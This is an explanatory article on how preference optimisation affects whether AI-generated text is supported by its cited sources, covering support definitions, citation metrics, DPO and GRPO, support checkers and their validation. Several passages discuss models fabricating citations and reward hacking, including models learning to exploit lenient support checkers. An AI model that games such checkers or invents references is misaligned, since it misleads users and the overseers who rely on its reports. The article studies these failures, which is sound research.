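# Preference optimisation and faithfulness to cited sources in generated text

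## What do faithfulness to a cited source and a preference signal mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment (a token) at a time, according to probabilities learned from a large body of writing. Much of its output is based on other documents, as when it summarises a report, writes an advertisement from a product sheet, or answers a question with numbered links to web pages. Researchers separately measure whether the documents support the text's claims and whether people, or programs standing in for them, prefer the text to alternatives. Developers routinely optimise models for preference, which raises the question of how this affects whether the documents support the claims.

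### Support, faithfulness and factuality

A source supports a sentence when the source, read alone, is enough to establish it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this definition into a test for human annotators, who judge whether an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to P, s", where P is a passage and s is a sentence. In the paper's example, the sentence is that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out. The passage doesn't state his age, but it supports the sentence because a reader can work out his age from the dates it gives for his birth (February 1943) and the album's release (November 1968).

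The test needs a sentence with a complete meaning. "He was 25 years old" cannot be checked until someone fills in from the conversation who he was and when, and annotators judge the filled-in version. It can also be unclear whether a source "alone" supports a claim. A passage with the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) supports the claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes only for a reader who knows that those films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues list this among the cases that annotators may find hard. Support checkers, which are programs that estimate support automatically, face the same difficulty.

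Faithfulness is the degree to which a whole text says only what its given or cited sources support, while factuality is truth about the world. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded factuality from their test. They treat the source as the reference and leave its quality to other measures.

An invented example shows how text can have one of these properties without another. Someone asks a search service about the Great Wall of China and gets four sentences, each with a citation.

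| Sentence in the answer | What the citation leads to | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-preserved stretches date from the Ming dynasty. | A museum page with the same dating | Yes | Yes |
| UNESCO made the wall a World Heritage Site in 1987. | A page of hiking routes with no mention of UNESCO | Yes | No |
| An astronaut on the Moon can see the wall with the naked eye. | A travel brochure containing exactly this claim | No | Yes |
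| A Chinese government survey put its total length at more than 21,000 kilometres. | An article in a journal that does not exist | Yes | No |

A fact-checker who ignored the citations would object only to the Moon claim. A reader who knew the wall only from the cited sources would accept that claim and reject the UNESCO and survey claims.

Errors like the UNESCO one are easy to miss because the link works. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) audited 4,863 citations that AI agents (models that search databases for themselves) attached to answers on open biomedical questions. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. Using a language model as judge, Jeong estimated that 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim. A judge from another model family gave an estimate of 10.6%, and Jeong left the comparison with human experts to later work. In one case, the agent gave a roughly correct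 figure for the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine and named the right trial, but attached the identifier of an ophthalmology study.

*CiteAudit* (2026) uses the term "citation hallucination" for a reference that looks plausible but matches no scholarly record, like the one to the missing journal. How common these are depends heavily on the system and the subject. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, even when they had real search results to draw on. A reader who follows such a link finds out at once. Jeong hypothesises that a real paper that fails to support the claim may do more harm than an obvious fabrication.

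The Moon sentence shows that a text can be faithful to its source and still be false, because it repeats the source's errors. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer may carry a correct citation when the cited document is wrong.

Calling a claim "unsupported" is also weaker than calling it "contradicted". In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) write R ⊨ c when a reference R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when it contradicts the claim. If R doesn't address the claim, neither holds, and the claim is still unsupported. On their faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if it contains any unsupported claim. On their factual criterion, it fails only if some claim contradicts the reference or is an untrue specific, such as a wrong date.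 A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails the first criterion but passes the second. When the reference is a three-word answer to a quiz question, the faithfulness criterion penalises harmless elaboration, and Valjakka and colleagues object to benchmarks that apply it there while claiming to measure factual correctness. They accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and for answers written from retrieved evidence. A citation is meant to show that the source supports the sentence, so a true sentence with the wrong citation is still unfaithful.

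The literature does not use these words consistently. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", which merges agreement with the facts and agreement with the source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) reports that the meaning of "hallucination" has also shifted, from content without a basis in the input to anything factually wrong. For Wallat and colleagues, a citation is faithful only if the cited document both supports the sentence and causally influenced it. If a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, and then finds a document that agrees, the citation fails their definition even if the document fully supports the sentence. They found that up to 57% of citations lacked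 this causal link. That is a separate problem from the one discussed here, where faithfulness concerns only the relation between the text and its sources, regardless of how the model produced the text.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses two scores for a cited answer. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to such support. Both are needed because an answer could get high recall by attaching a huge number of citations to every sentence, but its precision would be very low. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations fully support it together. For example, if a sentence mentions the cardiovascular benefits of cycling and cholesterol, and a different page covers each, both citations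 count. The answer about the Great Wall scores 50% on both measures, although three of its four sentences are true.

### Three settings

The experiments come from three settings, and a result from one need not carry over to another.

In the simplest case, a model writes from a source that someone gives it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Each text has one source and no citation, and the reader may never see the source. A pitch that adds a feature missing from the description is unfaithful even if the product has that feature. Contradicting the source is a plainer failure. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the FDA, the American drug regulator, rejected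 the first Ebola vaccine when the source article says the FDA approved it.

An answer engine is a search service that writes an answer from retrieved pages and cites them. It can make a second kind of error, in which a sentence matches one retrieved page but links to another. Some experiments can miss this error. For example, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) checks each sentence against all the retrieved passages together, so a claim attached to the wrong passage could still pass.

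In the remaining setting, the owner of a web page rewrites it in the hope that an answer engine will cite it, so the text being optimised is itself a source. Faithfulness here has to mean faithfulness to the original page or to the facts behind it. If the rewrite adds a false claim and the engine repeats it accurately, the answer is fully supported by the page it cites, like the Moon sentence, so checking the answer against that page may not reveal the problem.

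### Preference signals

A preference signal is any score or choice that ranks texts by how much a person or automated judge prefers them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows why such a signal is needed, using two short poems about an optimistic goldfish written by different models. The task has no correct answer, so the only available measure is which poem people prefer. The signals in use differ mainly in who or what makes the choice.

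- Human votes: a person compares two texts and picks one.
- Reward models: a program trained on many such votes gives any new text a number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, which *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is that the probability of preferring text A to text B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give 50%; a lead of one point gives about 73%.
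- Model judges: a general-purpose language model compares or grades texts on instruction, with no special training needed.
- Simulated audiences: a language model plays a set of characters who choose. El and Zou used 20 personas, all run on the small model GPT-4o mini, each of which wrote down its thoughts on two messages and then picked one.
- Selection by an answer engine: the engine retrieves many pages and cites a few.

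When a model acting as a simulated customer or answer engine picks a text or source to use, cite, buy from or vote for, its choice can be called a selection signal. Any set of pairwise choices yields a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one text to the other.

In each case, it matters what information the chooser sees. El and Zou define their audience as a function of the competing messages alone, so the personas choose without seeing the product description. A persona could react to an implausible boast, but it could not tell whether a pitch had invented a battery life. El and Zou measured misrepresentation separately, using another model that received both the description and the pitch.

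### How a signal shapes the text

Best-of-n sampling does not change the model. As Lambert describes it, the model writes n drafts for the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the draft with the highest score. If four drafts score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, does change the model, by training it further on the winning drafts. El and Zou used a version of this with two drafts per source and a majority vote of the audience personas, which trained the model to write what that audience preferred.

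Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a stored set of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and needs no separate reward model. For each pair it minimises −log σ(β[Δ log π − Δ log π_ref]), where Δ log π is the gap between the log-probabilities that the model in training assigns to the chosen and rejected answers, Δ log π_ref is the same gap in a frozen reference model, usually the starting model, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the trained model favours the chosen answer more strongly than the reference model did. Lambert points out that both answers' probabilities often fall, the rejected one's further. The model learns to separate chosen from rejected answers, so it will pick up whatever distinguishes them in the pairs, whether that is accuracy, length or a confident tone. DPO does not specify how the pairs are labelled. Pham and colleagues,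 for example, labelled the answer with the higher share of supported sentences as chosen.

Reinforcement learning has the model write new answers during training and adjusts it according to their rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model samples several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 9, 5, 5 and 1 give advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the best answer more probable and the worst less so, but limits how much each update can gain from a change in probability. In the standard form every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so a fabricated reference in a highly rewarded answer is reinforced as much as the sound sentences around it. Most set-ups maximise the reward minus a KL penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,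 a measure of how far the model's probability distribution is from the starting model's. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives the penalty's purpose as preventing reward hacking and preserving linguistic competence. But the penalty depends only on the size of the divergence, so it is the same for a shift towards embellishment as for an equally large shift towards accuracy.

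### Reward hacking and the question it raises

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective while doing worse on what it was meant to measure. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, applies this idea from Skalse and colleagues (2022) to references. Here, the measured objective is whether an answer looks sourced rather than whether it is, and only checking the references reveals the difference. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive, but it is a claim about what causes the fake citations, which is hard to establish. Naboulsi found that models given further training after initially learning from text invented citations far more often when a prompt asked for sources, yet he concluded only "possibly, but not proven". Models could produce the same pattern simply by following the request, and proving reward hacking would require an experiment that changes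 the reward during training.

A chooser who never opens the sources cannot reward support directly, but can still reward features that correlate with it, positively or negatively, such as exact figures, a firm tone or a long row of links. Optimisation then lowers support if the preferred drafts among those the model already writes tend to be less supported, and raises it if they tend to be better supported. Under the KL-penalised objective, as β falls from a very high value, the initial change in average support on a given prompt is exactly proportional to the covariance between reward and support among the starting model's answers. Stronger optimisation can move support in either direction, whatever that covariance, because the model begins to write answers it seldom wrote before.

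The obvious remedy is to add support to the objective. A support reward raises the score for supported sentences, and a support penalty lowers it for unsupported ones. Pham and colleagues use the simplest form of reward, the share of an answer's sentences to which a checker assigns a probability of support above some threshold. A trainer can add such a term to a preference score, with a weight that sets how much preference to trade for support. But the checker's verdict is a proxy for support, and a model can learn to exploit it like any other reward. The two questions are therefore what happens to support when the chooser does not open the sources, and whether a support term can repair the damage without reducing preference by more than developers would accept.

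## How do automatic checkers decide whether a source supports a sentence?

A support checker checks one sentence against one source at a time. To score a whole answer, researchers must choose which units of text to check, how much of the source to supply and how to combine the results. Two set-ups that use the same checker can therefore give the same answer quite different scores.

### From an answer to a score

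The checker first splits the answer into claims. Sentences are the simplest unit, but one sentence can contain several facts. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checkers, gives an example from a summary of an interview about air travel: some airlines argue that they cannot control weather or labour problems, and experts disagree. This sentence contains four facts: the airlines' position on each problem and the experts' disagreement on each. In the interview, the expert rejects the excuse about labour but accepts the one about weather. The claim that experts disagree about weather is therefore unsupported, so the whole sentence fails the check.

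Checking every fact separately would show where an error is, but it takes far more work. *MiniCheck* cites a set of biographies of 110–150 words, each containing 26–41 facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130–205 checks per biography. The paper reports that its own checkers perform well when they check whole sentences instead.

When a sentence cites several sources, each may support only part of it. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, therefore matches each citation with only the words it is meant to support, plus any neighbouring sentences that are based on the same source. Some pipelines also replace pronouns with names so that the checker can process each sentence without the rest of the answer.

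Next, the program needs the text of the source. On the open web, some downloads fail, and researchers disagree about how to count them. *CompareDR* (2026) gives its judge a label for insufficient material and tells it that a failed download is not a contradiction. *InsightRAG* (2026) marks references as unsupported if it cannot verify them, without running the judge. Long pages also cost more to process. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) has a small model summarise each page for the judge, which is cheaper but could make a faithful sentence look unsupported if the summary omits the relevant line.

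Many checkers accept only 512 tokens, but a cited web page can run to thousands of words. In *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) cut each page into chunks of up to 150 words, and the checker scores the sentence against each chunk. In an example from the documentation for Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, the source is one sentence about students gathering in a school library to study for their final exams. The checker gives a probability of 0.98 to the claim that the students are preparing for an examination and 0.01 to the claim that they are on vacation.

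When there are several chunks or sources, checkers commonly score each one separately and keep the highest score, so one supporting passage is enough. This fails when the evidence is spread across passages. If one passage gave George Harrison's date of birth and another gave the release date of his album, neither alone would establish how old he was when it came out. The alternative is to join the passages and score them together, as *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) does, but the joined text may be too long for a checker with a 512-token limit.

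A threshold, often 0.5, turns each probability into a yes or no, and the answer's score is the share of sentences that pass. Some methods average the probabilities instead. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one fabricated sentence scores 0.05, the average is still 0.86. Taking the minimum would give 0.05. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve automatic measures, suggests that the minimum could catch more subtle errors but also reject faithful texts more often. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) favours the average, on the hypothesis that it reduces the effect of the checker's mistakes, whereas a single underestimate can make the minimum far too low.

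The score also depends on which claims are counted. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* reports supported claims both as a share of the claims that have a link and as a share of all claims. An answer with ten claims, four of them linked and three of those supported, scores 75% on the first measure and 30% on the second.

### Checkers trained for the task

Similarity of wording is a poor measure of whether a source supports a sentence. In an example from *TRUE*, most of a summary matches a news report on the death of the American activist Phyllis Schlafly, but the summary gives her age as 87 instead of 92. Some researchers instead have a model generate questions from the summary, such as how old she was, and compare the answers found in the summary and the source. Malin and colleagues point out that this requires extra models to write and answer the questions, and that either can fail.

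Entailment classifiers address the problem more directly. They estimate whether someone who accepted a premise would conclude that a hypothesis is true. In a support check, the source is the premise and the sentence is the hypothesis. *TRUE* trained such a classifier from T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and a later version became a common choice for checking citations. Gao and colleagues list six datasets used to train it. Several contain near misses, which a model that only matched topics would handle badly. In one dataset, the sentences in a pair share most of their words but may swap the roles, so that the producer of a record becomes its drummer. Another uses revisions to Wikipedia, where one version of a sentence supports a claim and the other refutes it.

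The classifier outputs "1" for entailment and "0" otherwise, and researchers can use the probability it assigns to "1" as a continuous score. In *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment*, Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) used the classifier outside question answering. They applied it to documents that a language model had written to rank well in search results, to estimate how faithful the documents were to the existing collection.

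*AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a much smaller model, with 355 million parameters, and a broader training set of 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrasing and summarisation. Zha, Yang and colleagues recast every example as a pair of texts with a label for how well the second agrees with the first. To score an answer, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each sentence of the answer against every chunk, and averages the sentences' highest scores (*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, 2024).

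MiniCheck relies on a small number of deliberately hard examples. People cannot easily label real errors in large numbers, so *MiniCheck* has GPT-4 construct them:

1. A model splits a human-written claim into its separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination, much as the two dates establish Harrison's age.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. The document supports the claim.
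4. GPT-4 writes another version with one sentence missing. If a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows, this version becomes an example of a document that does not support the claim.

The two documents are nearly the same, so the checker has to learn to combine sentences and notice a missing link. A second procedure starts from real documents, summarises parts of them and deletes sentences one at a time to see which claims lose their support. The training data combines 14,000 examples from these two procedures with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The best checker trained this way has 770 million parameters. Bespoke Labs used the same method with newly generated examples for its 7-billion-parameter version, and raised the input limit to 32,000 tokens so that most sources don't need to be cut.

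### Model judges

A model judge checks support by following a rubric, which is a set of written instructions. In *InsightRAG*, the judge receives one claim from a survey article and the full text of the cited paper. It must label the claim as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported, and identify the strongest passage and its page. The judge may not use outside knowledge or infer anything from the paper's title. The page reference lets a person check the verdict quickly, which a probability alone does not.

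The "partial" label helps when a source supports only some of a sentence. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a sentence says that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania, but the cited page supports only the part about humidity. A yes-or-no checker has to pass or fail the whole sentence, while a judge can return "partial". Scoring rules treat this label differently. *InsightRAG* counts it as supported. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examines, accepts partial support for citation precision but requires full support for citation recall, so the Macquarie Island sentence would fail its recall test.

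In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combines two of these with a slower general-purpose model. It breaks a claim into parts and accepts it only if the parts hold, and it counts a contradiction only when two models agree. It uses the slower model unless both decision models rate the claim as supported with high confidence. In testing, about four claims in five needed the slower model, which limited the savings from this configuration.

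### Cost and use as rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model samples in training. If a run samples eight answers to each of 12,500 prompts, and each answer has ten sentences, checking every sentence once requires a million checks. Bespoke Labs reports that its checker processes more than 500 documents a minute on one graphics card. At that rate, the million checks would take about 33 hours. The company's page *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives a delay of about a fifth of a second per check.

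Calling a large model separately for every small claim is much slower. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues note in *VeriFastScore* that such methods can take 100 seconds or more per answer, which limits their use in training. At 100 seconds each, checking the 100,000 answers in the example one after another would take about 116 days. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. Rajendhran and colleagues instead trained one 8-billion-parameter model to extract and verify all the claims in a single pass, although it checks them against web search results rather than an answer's own citations.

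Low cost was therefore a large part of why small checkers were practical as rewards. On its own benchmark, *MiniCheck* reported performance comparable to GPT-4's at 1/400 of the cost. Judges are now an option too. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a citation reward from a model judge, and Hobbs and Hinson describe a panel of ten small open models that costs about 1/64 as much to run as a leading judge.

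### Citation recall and precision in ALCE

ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues, turned entailment scores into a standard procedure for checking cited answers. It uses 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, divides the sources into 100-word passages and allows at most three citations per sentence. A sentence has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and the checker finds that its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise its recall is 0. The answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences.

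Precision includes a test for redundant citations, which Gao and colleagues call "irrelevant". A citation c is irrelevant to sentence s if both of these conditions hold:

- φ(c, s) = 0, so the passage is not enough by itself;
- φ(the other cited passages joined, s) = 1, so the others are enough without it.

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Citation precision is the average of these scores over all citations in the answer. If two pages each fully support a sentence, both citations count even though one would be enough, because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

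An invented answer about Marie Curie, with three sentences and four citations, shows how this works.

| Sentence | Citations | Do they support it together? |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and in chemistry in 1911. | A (covers only the 1903 prize), B (covers only the 1911 prize) | Yes |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | C (a biography that gives her birthplace), D (a page about radium that does not) | Yes |
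| Marie Curie shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. | None | No |

Two of the three sentences pass, so citation recall is 67%. Pages A and B both count because they support their sentence together but neither is enough alone. Page C counts because it is enough alone. Page D is irrelevant because it is not enough alone and C is enough without it. Three of the four citations therefore count, so citation precision is 75%. Researchers often combine recall and precision into their harmonic mean, the citation F1, as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) does. Here it is 2 × 0.67 × 0.75 / (0.67 + 0.75), or about 71%.

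The redundancy test can lower an answer's precision for citing an additional accurate and relevant source, a flaw that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the first sentence also cites page E, another page about the 1903 prize. Page A now fails, because it is not enough alone and B and E are enough without it. Page E fails in the same way. Only B and C still count, and precision drops from 75% to 40%. Under the rule that Liu and colleagues gave their human annotators, A and E would also count, and precision would be 80%. Gao and colleagues could not automate that rule in 2023 because they found no model that reliably recognised partial support.

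ALCE also gives zero recall to any sentence without a citation, even a transition. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* scores an uncited statement 0 if it is a factual claim, which needs a source, and 1 if it is a transition, summary or step of reasoning, which doesn't.

### What the score leaves out

A support score does not depend on whether the source is reliable, so even a perfect checker would pass the travel brochure's claim about the Great Wall. *CompareDR* has its judge give separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the collected evidence as a whole does. It instructs the judge not to pass a citation just because other sources support the claim. The true UNESCO sentence with the wrong link would therefore fail the first check, but it would pass the second if the collected evidence supported it.

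The score also doesn't depend on whether a sentence is useful. Gao and colleagues tested a program that answered each question with the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. On one dataset, the program scored 98.7% for both citation recall and precision, while ChatGPT's recall was 73.6%. But the program's answers contained only 18.9% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. This difference is visible because ALCE measures correctness separately from citation support. A reward based on support alone would favour the copied sentences over ChatGPT's answers.

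A support check also cannot show whether the model used the source. In the Berlin example from Wallat and colleagues, the page supports the sentence, but the model would have written the same thing without it.

### SelfCite's test of dependence

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, measure this dependence by removing text from the model's input. Their model receives a long document with numbered sentences and cites some of them after each statement it writes. Let r be the statement, C the whole document and E the cited sentences. The test has two parts:

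- Probability drop is log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E). It is large if the model becomes much less likely to write the statement once the cited text is gone.
- Probability hold is log p(r | E) − log p(r | C). It is close to zero or positive if the cited text alone keeps the statement about as likely as before.

The reward is the sum of the drop and the hold. The term for the whole document cancels, which leaves log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E), where r is the statement, E is the cited sentences and C is the whole document. Suppose the log-probability of a statement is −10 with the whole document, −16 without the cited sentences and −11 with only those sentences. The drop is −10 − (−16) = 6, the hold is −11 − (−10) = −1 and the reward is 5. With natural logarithms, the statement is about 148 times as likely with only the cited sentences as with the rest of the document.

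Because the reward measures dependence rather than support, it can be low for a supported sentence and high for an unsupported one. For the Berlin sentence, the reward would be close to zero despite full support, because the model can supply the fact from memory. It would also be low if an uncited part of the document repeated the fact. But suppose a document says that researchers are testing a new drug, and the model writes that the drug works. The model might never have mentioned the drug without that passage, so the reward could be high although the passage does not support the claim.

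For each statement, Chuang and colleagues sampled ten candidate citations and kept the one with the highest reward. Across five sets of questions and summaries, this raised average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5, with GPT-4o judging support. The reward and GPT-4o's judgements therefore agreed often enough for the reward to improve citation F1, at least for this model and judge.

The researchers also trained the model on pairs with the improved citations as chosen and the original ones as rejected. Only the citations differed within each pair. Because the improved citations tended to be longer, the model could have learned to cite more text instead of better text, so they padded the shorter rejected citations with random nearby sentences. The trained model scored 77.9 without sampling alternatives and 79.1 with sampling. Choosing the best of ten citations cannot make a statement faithful if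 nothing in the document supports it.

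## How are support checkers validated, and how far can they be trusted?

Researchers validate a support checker by running it on sentences that people have labelled and measuring how well its output agrees with the human labels. How far the result can be trusted depends on the measure, the reliability of those labels, and how closely the test sentences resemble the text the checker will later score.

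### Measuring agreement with people

Plain accuracy, the share of sentences on which the checker matches the label, is misleading when most sentences are supported. In RAGTruth, a dataset of answers written from retrieved documents, 15,102 of the 16,371 test claims are supported, so a program that marked every claim as supported would be right 92% of the time while catching no errors.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging sensitivity, the share of unsupported sentences that the checker flags, and specificity, the share of supported sentences that it passes. Some benchmarks count "supported" as the positive result, which swaps the two names. A checker that passes everything has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss would average.

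Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and is defined as (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When one label is very common, kappa can be low even though raters seldom disagree. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), researchers judged whether rewritten scientific claims kept their meaning. Pairs of raters agreed on 78.9% of the claims they both saw, but 83% of the judgements were "same meaning", so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%. Kappa, in a version that allows for changing pairs of raters, was only 0.25. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.71 on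 the same data. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between datasets with very different proportions of supported sentences.

To validate checkers that return a score, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the ranking of texts by the checker's scores with their ranking by human scores. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold, so a checker with a high correlation can still pass far too many texts at the threshold a researcher chooses.

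The best checker can depend on the test. Zhang and colleagues used 12,681 pairs of statements and citations that people had labelled as full, partial or no support. They measured how well each checker's scores correlated with these labels, separated two levels of support, and ranked the best sources first. No checker was best on all three measures. The best ones had trouble with partial support, and measures of textual similarity beat entailment classifiers at ranking sources. The model judge in that 2024 comparison was GPT-3.5, whose rank correlation with the human labels was at most 0.18, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges.

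All these measures treat the human label as correct. If two annotators each mislabel 10% of sentences, independently of each other, they will agree on 82% of sentences, and a perfect checker will match either annotator only 90% of the time. A checker that is correct 88% of the time will score about 80%. If the checker and the annotators mistakenly accept the same plausible sentences, the score will instead be too high.

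### LLM-AggreFact

The main public test of support checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 human-labelled datasets, which include news summaries, meeting summaries and answers from search engines. The score is the unweighted average of balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets, so a dataset with 358 claims counts as much as RAGTruth, which has more than half of all the claims.

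In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported a score of 79.51 for GauntletScore, their system of several models. This was above every average on the public leaderboard, but effectively tied with the next best score, 79.45, which falls within the 95% confidence interval of 78.47 to 80.53. Hobbs and Hinson are founders and shareholders of the company that sells GauntletScore. As precautions, they froze the system before the test, ran the test set once and released a prediction for every claim, so anyone can recompute the score. But they keep the code, prompts and names of the underlying models secret, so nobody else can rerun the system. The test labels are also public, so any model on the leaderboard may have seen them in training.

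GauntletScore, one of the best available systems, passes an average of 81.9% of supported claims and flags 77.2% of unsupported ones. It gets roughly one claim in five wrong, at least as measured against these labels, and its error rates vary widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Type of text | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 89.9% | 88.7% |
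| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of news articles | 95.0% | 57.9% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims and their cited sources | 71.2% | 92.7% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 60.5% | 59.5% |

GauntletScore has the best leaderboard score on the news summaries, even though it misses 24 of the 57 unsupported claims. On ExpertQA, it and the six leading published systems are not much better than chance, with the published systems scoring between 59.0 and 60.6. The ExpertQA claims may be too hard for current checkers, or the labels may be unreliable. Balanced accuracy can't distinguish these explanations.

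Long sources are also harder to check. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy falls from 81.0 when the source has fewer than 200 words to 77.4 when it has 800 or more, which is a concern for answer engines that cite whole web pages. GauntletScore is much more reliable when it passes a claim confidently. It settled a fifth of claims without its slower model, and those verdicts were right 98.7% of the time.

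### Similar scores, opposite errors

Two checkers with the same score can make different mistakes, which matters especially when one of them supplies a training reward. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight general-purpose models as judges of citations in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They tested the models on a long report covering 25 topics, from calculus to Antarctic penguins, after altering about 60% of its cited claims. One altered claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum. The calculus textbook cited for it covers the right topic but defines the series as an infinite sum.

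For each of 624 claim–citation pairs, each judge decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, making 1,248 decisions in all. Six models proposed the reference labels, and a human reviewer checked every label and settled the 378 cases in which the models disagreed. By these labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant but only 18.4% supported the claim.

Leung and colleagues scored the judges by F1, which here combines precision (the share of citations passed by a judge that were good) and recall (the share of good citations that the judge passed). On support, the eight F1 scores ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the test could not establish which judge was best. The table compares two judges with similar scores. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

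| Judge | F1 | Kappa | Good citations rejected | Bad citations passed | All citations passed (correct share: 18.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.580 | 18% | about 14% | about 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 0.590 | 47% | about 2% | about 12% |

If its verdicts had been used as a training reward, GPT-5.4-mini would have rewarded about 70 bad citations and about 94 good ones. GPT-OSS-120B would have rewarded only about a dozen bad citations, but would have left nearly half of the good ones unrewarded. Leung and colleagues expect models trained with a lenient judge to exploit its leniency, and models trained with a strict judge to hedge or cite less. They did not train any models to test this.

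Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient also depends on the question. All eight judges were stricter than the human-reviewed labels on relevance, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of sources, but three of the eight were more lenient than the labels on support. Price did not predict accuracy, even though the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

These results come from a single document with planted errors, and two of the eight judges had helped propose the labels. The ranking also changed on the disputed cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 on support overall, at 0.750, but scored 0.672 on these cases, while GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.671 to 0.780.

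### Checkers that miss the relevant errors

A checker can agree with people about overall quality and still miss unsupported claims. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three models write 1,800 summaries of clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and insurers. A small entailment classifier scored each sentence against the trial record. To validate these scores, one annotator rated 51 outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, including numerical accuracy and the reporting of side effects.

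The average entailment score had a rank correlation of 0.304 with the overall human rating, the strongest of the three automatic measures that Williams tried. The 95% confidence interval, 0.03 to 0.53, is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a fairly strong one. Unsupported claims were the most serious problem in the summaries, with an average rating of 1.55 out of 3, but the entailment score's correlation with the ratings of that problem was −0.058. The sample was small, so a weak positive correlation is still possible (the interval is roughly −0.33 to 0.22), but there is no evidence that the classifier detected unsupported claims.

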